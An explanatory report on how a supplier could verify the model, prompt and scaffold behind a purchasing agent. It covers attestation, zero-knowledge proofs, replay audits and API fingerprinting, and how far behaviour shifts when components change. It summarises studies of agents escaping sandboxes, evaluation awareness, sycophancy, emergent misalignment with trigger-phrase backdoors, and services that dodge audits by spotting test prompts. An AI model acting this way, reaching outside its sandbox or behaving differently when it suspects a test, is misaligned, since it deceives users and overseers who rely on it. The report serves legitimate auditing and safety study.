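Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware also measures the software loaded at launch and signs a report of the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) points out that an agent needs two of these reports, because its scaffold runs on an ordinary processor and its model runs on graphics processors (GPUs).

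Suppose the wholesaler runs an open-weight model and its scaffold on one protected server. A check could have four steps:

1. The supplier sends the agent a fresh random number, so that the agent cannot answer with an old report.
2. The processor signs a report that contains the random number, the agent's public key and a hash of the software loaded at launch.
3. The GPU signs its own report. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), an NVIDIA GPU creates a signing key as it starts up and certifies it with a second key embedded in the chip.
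4. The supplier traces both signatures back to Intel and NVIDIA, then compares the software's hash with the one in the manifest.

From then on, the supplier accepts only orders signed with the key in the report. If that key never leaves the protected environment, this also stops instance spoofing, where someone attaches a genuine ID to a different agent.

The launch hash covers only what the machine loads at launch. If the weights and system prompt load later, the scaffold has to hash them itself and add those hashes to the report. Otherwise, the scaffold would pass the check with any model.

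The supplier also has to know what the hash stands for. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, stresses that attestation is useful only to the extent that the checker can interpret it. If the scaffold's code is public, the supplier can build the program and compute the expected hash. If the code is secret, an auditor could inspect it and sign a statement that this hash belongs to a scaffold that enforces the $20,000 payment limit.

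Attestation slows a model only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, and the loss shrank as they processed more text at once. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites an overhead of under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

According to the same survey, designers have favored low overhead over resistance to physical attacks. This is a serious weakness here because the supplier is checking the wholesaler, who may own the machine. A report from a server in a large cloud company's data center is therefore better evidence than one from a server in the wholesaler's back office.

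If the wholesaler rents its model, it can attest its own scaffold, prompt and tool list, but only the developer can attest the servers that run the model. Zhou notes that most hosted model services lack the hardware set-up needed for this. Without the developer's report, the supplier would see which model name the scaffold requests but would miss change A.

Parts of the agent may also sit outside the protected environment. *When Agents Handle Secrets* lists memory services, tool interfaces and the channels between agents as examples. Like a manifest, attestation does not protect against instructions hidden in a product page.

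### Proof of execution in BAID

A cryptographic proof doesn't require the supplier to trust a chip maker. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, built BAID, which takes an agent's program code as its identity. BAID runs the program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a proof along with the program's output. For a program *P* with public inputs *x*, private inputs *w* and output *y*, the proof establishes that

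*P*(*x*, *w*) = *y* and Commit(*P*) = *C*,

where *C* is a short value, computed from the program much as a hash is, that the agent's owner registered on a blockchain in advance. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the program or seeing *w*. If the wholesaler changes the program, it can no longer produce valid proofs under the registered value.

BAID first proves that the operator's face matches a stored template, then that the agent's configuration file matches a hash on the blockchain. It then proves each turn of the agent's work. Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so the supplier only has to check the last. Lin and colleagues timed a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip.

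| Step | Time to create the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn of work | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

The program ran for less than 20 milliseconds at each step, so creating the proofs took nearly all the time, about 160 seconds for the whole sequence. That delay is acceptable for a wholesale stock order but not for a card payment at a checkout. The proof also grows by about 250 KB with each step, which would make a single chain for a year of orders impractical.

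BAID's proof does not cover the model's inference. The agent's program sends a prompt to a remote service, such as OpenAI's. BAID treats the reply as outside data and uses a technique called zkTLS to prove that it came from a particular server over an encrypted connection. The supplier could learn that OpenAI's server sent the reply, but not which model wrote it. Zhou describes BAID as proving a model's entire computation in about 120 seconds, but Lin and colleagues' own account of the protocol contradicts this.

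The evidence about the server can also be forged. In this design, the machine that runs the agent holds the TLS session keys. The server uses the same keys, so a dishonest wholesaler could write a false reply and encrypt it as if the server had sent it. Other zkTLS designs prevent this by having a third party hold part of the keys or relay the traffic. The face check has a similar weakness. It proves that two lists of numbers are similar, so someone who had stolen the stored template could submit it as the new photograph.

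Researchers have proved inference itself, but much more slowly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Each pass produces one token, which is a word or part of a word, so proving a 2,000-token answer at that rate would take more than 18 days.

### Replay and why answers differ

An auditor can avoid these proofs by rerunning the model on the same input and comparing the answers. Zhou's capability-bound certificates include a three-level reproducibility commitment for this purpose. The "full" level requires a rerun to give exactly the same text, while the "statistical" level requires the text to be similar enough. The third level requires neither, and an agent at that level drops one tier on Zhou's trust scale.

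The agent keeps a log with a hash of every input and output, the model's version and the random seed, which is the number that determines any random choices. Sender and receiver both sign each entry, so a dishonest agent can't invent a more convenient input afterwards. An auditor asks for the original text, checks it against the hashes and reruns the declared model. Zhou's main measure of similarity is

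CharMatch = (positions where both texts have the same character) / (length of the longer text).

In the purchasing example, the supplier would have signed its own messages, but the system prompt and memory come from the wholesaler. The auditor would have to compare the prompt with the manifest and the memory with the dated hashes of its backups.

The method needs no special hardware, but identical inputs often produce different answers. One reason is that the software is usually designed to pick each token at random from the likely candidates. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most likely token, but the answers still vary. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers.

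Most of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. In a model, the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, the type of GPU and the software version. Some models also send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, called experts, and other customers' requests can affect which experts are free. A tiny difference may change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

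Zhou measured the effect on nine models from seven companies, using 100 prompts at temperature zero. Two answers from the same model had an average CharMatch of 0.538, against 0.114 for answers from different models. But the same-model average ranged from 0.169 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-4.1 at 0.617. (These figures should be read with some caution, because Zhou reports ten repetitions of each prompt, which would need 9,000 calls, but only 5,400 calls in total.) The best single cut-off was 0.146, barely below Kimi K2.5's average, so an honest agent using that model would probably often fail the check.

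In a second test, Zhou fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give each a hidden backdoor. With ten replayed prompts, the check detected the altered models about 99 percent of the time. This suggests that the check can detect change B, at least in models that normally give consistent outputs when a prompt is repeated. With a model like Kimi K2.5, an auditor could not so easily tell a backdoor from ordinary variation.

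Comparing whole texts is a crude method, because one early difference spoils the rest of the comparison. Karvonen and colleagues compare tokens one at a time instead. The auditor feeds the agent's finished answer into a trusted copy of the model and checks, at each position, which token the model would have chosen after the agent's own text so far. Many systems make the random choice by adding noise to each token's score and taking the highest total,

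ℓ<sub>i</sub> + *T* · g<sub>i</sub>,

where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and g<sub>i</sub> is the noise. With the same seed, the auditor gets the same noise. If the auditor's choice differs from the agent's, the gap between the two totals shows how suspicious the difference is. Rounding usually causes small gaps, while a different model causes larger ones.

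More than 98 percent of tokens matched in honest runs. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model from its 4-bit quantized version almost perfectly. The 98 percent figure describes single tokens, although Zhou cites it as evidence that reruns reproduce nearly the whole answer. If each token had an independent 98 percent chance of matching, two 100-token answers would match completely only 13 percent of the time (0.98<sup>100</sup>).

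The token method also takes fairly little compute, since a model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one. But the auditor needs the weights, so for a closed model, only the developer or someone it gives access to could run the test.

The auditor doesn't have to replay every order. Zhou shows that if *n* randomly chosen cases all pass, the share of all cases that would fail is, with confidence 1 − α, at most

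1 − α<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

If 50 replayed orders all come back clean, the auditor can be 99 percent confident that the wholesaler cheated on no more than about 9 percent of orders. With 200 clean replays, that limit falls to 2.3 percent. Choosing from past orders prevents the wholesaler from behaving well only when it expects a test. Cheating on one order in 100 could still go undetected, and that order might be the largest of the year.

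Replay also becomes impossible once nobody can run the old model. If the developer makes change A and withdraws the previous version, the auditor can no longer confirm last spring's orders. If old orders suddenly failed to replay, that would at least suggest that the model behind the name had changed.

### Statistical tests from outside

A tester who has no logs or hardware reports can still compare the answers a service gives with those of a known model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put this on a firm statistical footing. Their tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which pairs of answers agree. The test statistic is

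*D* = *S*<sub>PP</sub> + *S*<sub>QQ</sub> − 2*S*<sub>PQ</sub>,

where *S*<sub>PP</sub> is the average agreement between two of the trusted copy's answers, *S*<sub>QQ</sub> is the same for the service, and *S*<sub>PQ</sub> is the average agreement between one answer from each. If the models are the same, *D* should be close to zero. To judge whether a value is too large to be chance, the tester can shuffle the two sets of answers together many times and see how often a random split gives a value as large.

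The test used about 25 prompts, with ten answers to each, and detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4 percent. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Quantization or a badly implemented setting would also cause a difference, so the result doesn't mean that the eleven endpoints were fraudulent. Some of them, though, gave answers as far from those of the published weights as a different model's would have been.

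Later audits checked for outright model substitution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It tested 24 endpoints from three services with LLMmap, a program that sends chosen questions to a model and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. For example, two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

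To check how reliable these results were, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three running the declared model and three running a substitute. LLMmap had a false alarm rate of 3 percent and missed 5 percent of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test had a false alarm rate of 4.67 percent and missed 18.67 percent of substitutions.

These error rates matter more when substitution is rare. If 5 of every 100 endpoints substituted a model, LLMmap would detect nearly all of them but would also flag about 3 of the 95 that didn't, so almost four in ten flags would be false. A supplier should treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, not as proof of substitution.

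A correct fingerprint also doesn't guarantee normal behavior. On a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent, while the versions from the three shadow services scored about 37 percent. LLMmap still identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues could not determine why the scores differed. They also warn that a pass is valid only for the period of the test, because a service can change its model the next day.

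Detecting such a change requires repeated testing, which used to be expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) cut the cost by sending only the letter "x" and recording the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. They estimated that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The new method was also much better at telling changed models from unchanged ones when tested on 290 slightly altered models. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but adapters such as LoRA were harder to detect because they alter a model less.

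Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record to check these against, and the two companies that answered their questions would not give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from a change in the server software, and only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned probabilities.

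Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model without needing token probabilities. They search for prompts to which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens. Near temperature zero, even a tiny change to the weights can make a prompt that used to produce both tokens produce only one. The method costs a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that rely on text alone. They tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 companies. It works best where users can set the temperature, which not every developer allows.

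Outside tests can also find faults that hashes miss. The same paper describes how bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone noticed, affecting 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. A hash of the weights would not have detected a fault in the servers.

A dishonest service can try to evade the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes services that recognize test questions and answer only those with the genuine model, or that mix in answers from a cheaper model at random. Mixing works well against Gao and colleagues' test because *D* shrinks with the square of the share of requests sent to the cheaper model. If that share is a tenth, *D* falls to a hundredth of its value for a complete swap, and the tester needs far more samples. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*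 (2025), fingerprinting fails to detect a quantized copy of the right model.

The wholesaler can use all these tests more easily than the supplier because it can send any prompt to the model it rents. An hourly check would give it a good chance of noticing change A. The supplier sees only orders and delivery queries, which pass through the wholesaler's prompt and scaffold. If the purchasing agent answers free-form questions, the supplier could ask the same ones every week and look for changes in the answers, but it couldn't tell a new model from an edited prompt. If the agent sends only structured orders, the supplier has almost nothing to test.

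### What each check would reveal

In the table, "developer" means the company that serves the rented model. Change A is the developer's unannounced update to that model, B is fine-tuning, C is the swap to a cheaper model, and D is the edited prompt with a new payment tool.

| Check | A | B | C | D | Must the operator cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Only if the developer attests its servers and the weights they load | Yes, if the report covers the weights | Yes, if the report covers the weights or the scaffold's model setting | Yes, if the report covers the prompt and tool list | Yes; for a rented model, the developer must too |
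| BAID | No | Only if the program or configuration file changes | Only if the program, configuration file or server changes | Only if the prompt and tools are in the program or configuration file | Yes |
| Replay | Probably, if the old version still runs or old orders stop matching | Probably, if the auditor can run the original model | Probably, unless the model's answers vary widely | Possibly, if the change affects the replayed answers | Yes, by supplying logs; for a closed model, the auditor also needs access from the developer |
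| Outside tests | Often, but not the cause | Often; small adapters are harder to detect | Usually, unless the models are close relatives or the service mixes them | Possibly for the prompt; the tool only if it affects the answers | No, but the tester must be able to send prompts |

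## How far behavior moves when the model, the prompt or the scaffold changes

A successful check shows the supplier only which parts the purchasing agent is running. The supplier still has to judge whether a changed part will make the agent act differently, and the supplier's earlier figure of 2 percent for an updated lookup tool was a guess. Researchers have measured the effects of some changes, but usually for one component at a time and rarely in settings like wholesale trade.

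### New versions of a model

The clearest recent comparison of model versions concerns whether an agent stays inside its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something just outside that would help them finish. According to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic built more than 1,700 fixed scenarios from 26 such sandboxes and ran six models through all of them, without the safeguards in its released products and without telling the models that they could leave.

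Mythos 5 used outside material in ways that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in 25.8 percent of scenarios. The rate was 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6 and 1.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models. A separate test with more than 1,800 scenarios counted how often a model used credentials, files or other material from outside the sandbox. That rate fell from 39 percent for Mythos 5 to 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. If the scenarios are independent, the margin of error on the lower figure is under one percentage point, so chance cannot explain the fall. Chance could easily explain the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which scored 3.3 percent.

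An operator that moved its agent from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 would keep the same LEI, so an operator binding wouldn't reflect the change. A hash of the weights would change, and so would a manifest, since it would list the new version's name even if Anthropic supplied no hash.

Some of the improvement may come from models getting better at spotting tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43 percent of transcripts from its automated audits, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Test awareness is probably not the main explanation, because Opus 5.5 scored 36 percent, close to Mythos 5.1, yet misused outside material at most about an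 eighth as often. This comparison is rough because the awareness scores and misuse rates come from different tests. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models did better, but its researchers think that training on respecting boundaries may have helped.

A new version can also improve in one respect and get worse in another. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In some cases it was more willing to follow a system prompt that told it to assert things it knew to be false. A supplier negotiating with an agent might care more about that than about sandboxes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives similarly mixed results. Compared with Opus 5, the new model did better in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and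 influence operations. It matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported test of resistance to hidden instructions, but as an agent it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A counterparty could have learned from a changed hash that the weights were new, but not which of these behaviors had changed or in which direction.

Developers can miss a change in their own model's behavior. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had passed OpenAI's standard tests and done well in a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off. OpenAI first edited the system prompt to limit the damage, then began restoring the earlier version on April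 28. A purchasing agent with this fault might accept whatever delivery date a supplier proposed. Because the name GPT-4o never changed, a manifest that listed only the name would not have shown the update or its withdrawal. A hash would have shown both, but only if OpenAI had published one.

An older study shows how easily people misread such changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84 to 51 percent, and the share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a change in behavior is not a loss of capability. The study's first draft had asked only about primes. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June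 version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had detected a change in the default guess, not in mathematical skill. Many of the June programs failed because the model had wrapped them in formatting marks that the test did not remove.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right about capability, but a counterparty often depends on behavior. A model that starts wrapping its order form in formatting marks will break the supplier's ordering software if the software expects a bare form. OpenAI offered both versions of GPT-4 under dated names, so a manifest would have shown the switch if it listed the dated name rather than just "gpt-4".

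### Fine-tuning

Training a model for one narrow purpose can change how it behaves in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025, later published in *Nature*), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the model supplies an insecure program without mentioning the flaw. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

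The control models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure programs answered normally. So did those trained on the same insecure programs with requests that gave a good reason for them, such as a computer security class. This suggests that the misaligned answers came from the apparent intent to deceive the user, since the code was the same. In another variant, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase appeared, so a tester who did not know it would have found nothing wrong.

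In change B, the wholesaler fine-tunes its model on past orders, a much more benign training set. But if some of those orders came from a buyer who routinely misled suppliers, the wholesaler could not assume the model would learn only how to buy.

The effects of narrow fine-tuning are broad but uneven, so a few test questions can miss them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong runs that improved alignment while fitting the training data equally well. If the first result holds more widely, an auditor with the parent model's weights could use them to choose test questions for a fine-tuned version. A lineage record would then be more useful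 than a bare hash because it would identify which parent to examine.

A hash of the weights would reveal change B if it covered any adapter, and so would a manifest that included that hash. As with Liu and Tsai's quantized files, neither would show how serious the change was.

### Different instructions and safeguards around the same weights

An operator can change an agent's behavior about as much by editing the system prompt. In the Siren test, Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the prompt, including one that told the model to stop and say so when a task needed something it had not been given. Faisal reports that this made every model 68 to 96 percent less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios without the added text and, according to 杨, in about 2 percent or less with it. Such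 an edit would change the manifest's system prompt line but not a hash of the weights.

The wording of the task also mattered. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Some scenarios gave the agent sweeping control of its machine, or asked it to search exhaustively and list every place it had looked. Faisal reports that when Anthropic cut such text, the rate dropped much more, by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Anthropic put such search instructions in the task description. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be an employee's message asking it to try everything to find a missing invoice. No manifest would list that message, because it lasts for only one task.

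Anthropic tried two other measures. One was a tool that let the model report weaknesses in the sandbox, and the other was auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. The table combines Faisal and 杨's figures for misuse of outside material when none of the three measures was used and when all three were.

| Model | No added measures | Rules, reporting tool and auto mode |
|---|---|---|
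| Mythos 5 | 25.8% | 0.1% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 0.6 to 1.6% | 0% |

Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 cuts misuse by more than 24 percentage points in the first column and by a tenth of a point in the second. The effect of changing the model therefore depends on its surroundings. A supplier that sees a new model on line 1 of the manifest cannot judge how much the change matters without knowing which safeguards are on line 7. Likewise, removing the safeguards would be far more dangerous with the older model than with the newer one.

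Developers also use prompts to repair faults in their models. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely fixed this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. Operators using the API write their own prompts and do not get these repairs automatically. A hospital therefore could not assume from a good test result on claude.ai that an outside agent with the same weights would do as well.

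Safeguards can determine which model answers a request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to organizations that apply for access. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable's filters block requests such as writing an exploit, as well as most biology research tasks. Anthropic instead returns an answer from Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests or Opus 5 for biology requests.

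A hash of the weights could not distinguish Fable from Mythos, and for a blocked request it would identify a model that had not written the answer. The hospital might ask an agent built on Fable to help with a virus study and receive a reply from Opus 5. The filters also affect how often this happens. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. To cover these cases, the operator would have to list the filters and fallback models in its manifest, and the developer would have to tell the operator whenever either changed.

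### Different scaffolds around the same weights

Most measurements of scaffolds come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, agents try to fix real faults in open-source software. *Why benchmarking is hard* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on this benchmark by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

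The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, led by researchers at Princeton University, found a larger gap on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. Under the same automatic grading, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with the project's own scaffold and 78 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming work, a gap of 36 points. The researchers later corrected errors in the grading and raised the Claude Code score to 95 percent, so part of an agent's apparent failure can be a fault in the test.

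These results show how well an agent can do a task, but not how honest or careful it is. In the logs behind the leaderboard's scores, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*) found agents that misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks, which an accuracy score alone would not reveal. A supplier that wants to know whether the purchasing agent will pay the right invoice needs tests for that kind of mistake.

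If the wholesaler replaced its scaffold, its LEI and the hash of the weights would stay the same, and only the scaffold's line in the manifest would change. That line would also change with every routine software update. The studies compared scaffolds built by different teams, and a weekly update from one vendor would usually change behavior much less. Without measurements of ordinary updates, the supplier has no good way to replace its guess of 2 percent.

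### One identity record on three models

Zhao and Zhao's earlier proposal defines an agent by its records and code, which survive a change of model. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) then tested how much an agent's identity record determines its behavior. They wrote records for 16 invented agents, each giving the agent's name, its "parent" identity, its mission, its values in order of priority, its working habits, and the rules for changing the record. They installed every record on three configurations of GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol, inside the same scaffold, and ran 32 tests on each combination. GPT-6 Astra graded the 1,536 answers. The table gives average scores, in percent, for the first eight records.

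| What the tests measured | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts from the record | 75.9 | 71.4 | 77.7 |
| Choosing actions that fit the agent's values and habits | 56.2 | 56.8 | 79.7 |
| Resisting false claims about its identity | 57.0 | 55.5 | 65.6 |
| Keeping its identity through long distractions | 83.8 | 70.3 | 92.8 |
| Accepting authorized changes and refusing others | 85.2 | 61.7 | 89.1 |
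| Keeping track of its lineage | 87.5 | 78.1 | 78.1 |

The three models were within 7 points at recalling the record, but up to 23.5 points apart at acting on it. For the other eight records, the gaps were about 2 points for recall and 28 for acting on them. If the purchasing agent's record put accuracy before speed, change C, the swap to a cheaper model, might hardly affect its answers to questions about that rule but make its orders worse. An identifier bound to the record would stay the same on all three models, while a hash of the weights or a manifest would change.

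The exact scores are less certain than the pattern. Zhao and Zhao collected only one answer per test from each agent. When Claude Opus 5 graded the answers for the first eight records, its average was 12.5 points lower than Astra's, and the two graders gave the same grade less than half the time. All three models came from one developer. Zhao and Zhao compared fresh installations, so they did not test what happens when an agent with a year of memories moves from one model to another.

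They also asked the agents to describe themselves in four sentences, as the supplier might ask the purchasing agent who it is. Of the 48 descriptions, 14 included the agent's own name, 39 included the label of the software it was running in, and only one identified its parent. Yet every agent correctly gave its name and its parent when asked directly for each. In a follow-up with eight records, replacing the software's label in the start-up text raised the number of descriptions that included the agent's own name from one to seven. What an agent calls itself depends partly on incidental text in the scaffold, so the supplier should not use it as an identifier.

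Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, compared an agent's answers with and without its identity document, keeping the model the same. The agent, Ada, is a research assistant that receives the document at the start of every session. The document lists eleven values, describes Ada's voice and gives some sample answers. On one question, 200 samples with the document had 55 different openings, while 200 samples without it all began the same way.

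Tanner measured the difference between answers with and without the document as the distance √JSD(*P*, *Q*), where *P* and *Q* are the two distributions of answers. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), with *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*),

and KL measures how far one distribution departs from another. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and √ln 2, or about 0.83, if they have no answers in common. For three of seven questions it was at least 0.73, close to the maximum. For the other four it was between 0.27 and 0.61. Tanner's explanation is that the document has most influence where the model has no settled way of answering, and less where its earlier training already gave it one. A manifest that covered the document would signal its removal, but a hash of the weights would not.

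In the same study, Ada's answers seemed to become more uniform as Tanner lengthened sessions by repeating one bureaucratic text. With varied text, the effect was undetectable up to 150,000 tokens, so a test for drift can mislead if it uses repetitive text. Drift caused by length alone would mean that an agent's behavior changes with no change to any component. Tanner studied only one agent, which also contributed to the research, so other agents may still drift in long sessions.

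### How well each anchor predicts behavior

The operator's identity is the weakest guide to behavior, because an operator can change the model, the prompt or the scaffold and still be the same operator. A company that ran Mythos 5 could have had a misuse rate of 25.8 percent or 0.1 percent in the Siren scenarios, depending on what it put around the model. A careful company is more likely to be near the lower rate, and that is mainly what a good reputation predicts. None of these studies compared operators directly.

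A matching hash of the weights rules out a new model version and most fine-tuning, and lets the supplier use other people's test results. How well it predicts behavior depends on the model. With a matching hash, the Siren result could still be anywhere from 0.1 to 25.8 percent for Mythos 5, but only from 0 to at most 1.6 percent for Mythos 5.2. A counterparty can therefore learn more from the hash of a model that behaves well even without added safeguards. This applies only to the behavior that Siren tests, and the same model might depend heavily on its prompt for something else, such as honesty in a negotiation.

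A matching deployment configuration is the best evidence that the agent will behave as it did before, although the configuration doesn't include the wording of each task or the agent's memory. But perhaps only the wholesaler has ever run this exact configuration, while thousands of people may have tested the weights. If the configuration matches, the supplier can decide that its own 200 clean orders still count. If it changes, the supplier often has to rely on tests of the separate parts, and the Siren results show how misleading those can be.

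Few studies vary all the components in one design. Siren comes closest, because it tested six models in the same scenarios with different instructions, an extra tool and an extra safeguard. But all six came from Anthropic, and the published comparisons do not cover different scaffolds or an agent with a long memory. The scaffold benchmarks mostly measure task success, and Zhao and Zhao kept the scaffold fixed.

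Cost is one likely reason. Suppose a researcher wanted to test every combination of three models, three prompts and three scaffolds, and to tell a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, this would take about 2,300 runs of each combination, or about 62,000 runs for all 27. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, so at a similar price per run the study would cost about $114,000. Developers might well replace some of the models before the study was finished.

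## Deciding which changes require a new identifier or version

The wholesaler can't wait for better measurements before it updates its agent. After each change, it has to decide whether the supplier's 200 clean orders should still count. It has three options:

- No new entry. The agent's record stays as it is, for example after a restart or a new note in memory.
- A new version. "buyer-4471" keeps its history and gains a dated entry describing the change.
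- A new identifier. The agent starts a fresh record, with a link to the old one.

### What should trigger a new identifier?

The simplest rule is to issue a new identity whenever a hash changes. A program can apply this rule without judgment, and both sides will get the same answer. But the agent would get a new identity after a file conversion that left every weight the same, and about 52 new identities a year if the wholesaler updates its tools weekly. The rule would also miss change A if the developer publishes no hash.

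Alternatively, the two companies could agree on a list of which types of change require a new version and which require a new identifier. A security patch might require only a new version, while adding a tool might require a new identifier. The wholesaler could then classify a change before release with almost no work. But a change's type doesn't determine its effect. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have counted as routine, yet it made the model flatter its users. The wholesaler could also describe a change as whichever type suited it.

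A measured change in behavior is closest to what the supplier cares about, but measuring it takes many trials and detects only changes in behavior that someone thought to test.

The wholesaler can combine hashes to detect changes, a list to classify the clear cases and tests to decide the rest. Medical device regulators already use lists and tests in this way.

### Device identifiers for software

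The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires medical devices to carry a Unique Device Identifier (UDI) with two parts. The device identifier (UDI-DI) identifies a model and is the key to its database entry. The production identifier (UDI-PI) identifies a unit of production, which for software means a release. A third code, the Basic UDI-DI, groups related models. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU's member states, explains how the three codes relate in *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018).

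| Code | What it identifies | What calls for a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Basic UDI-DI | Software with the same intended purpose, risk class and essential design | A change to one of these |
| UDI-DI | One model of the software | A change to its performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data |
| UDI-PI | One release | A minor revision, such as a bug fix or security patch |

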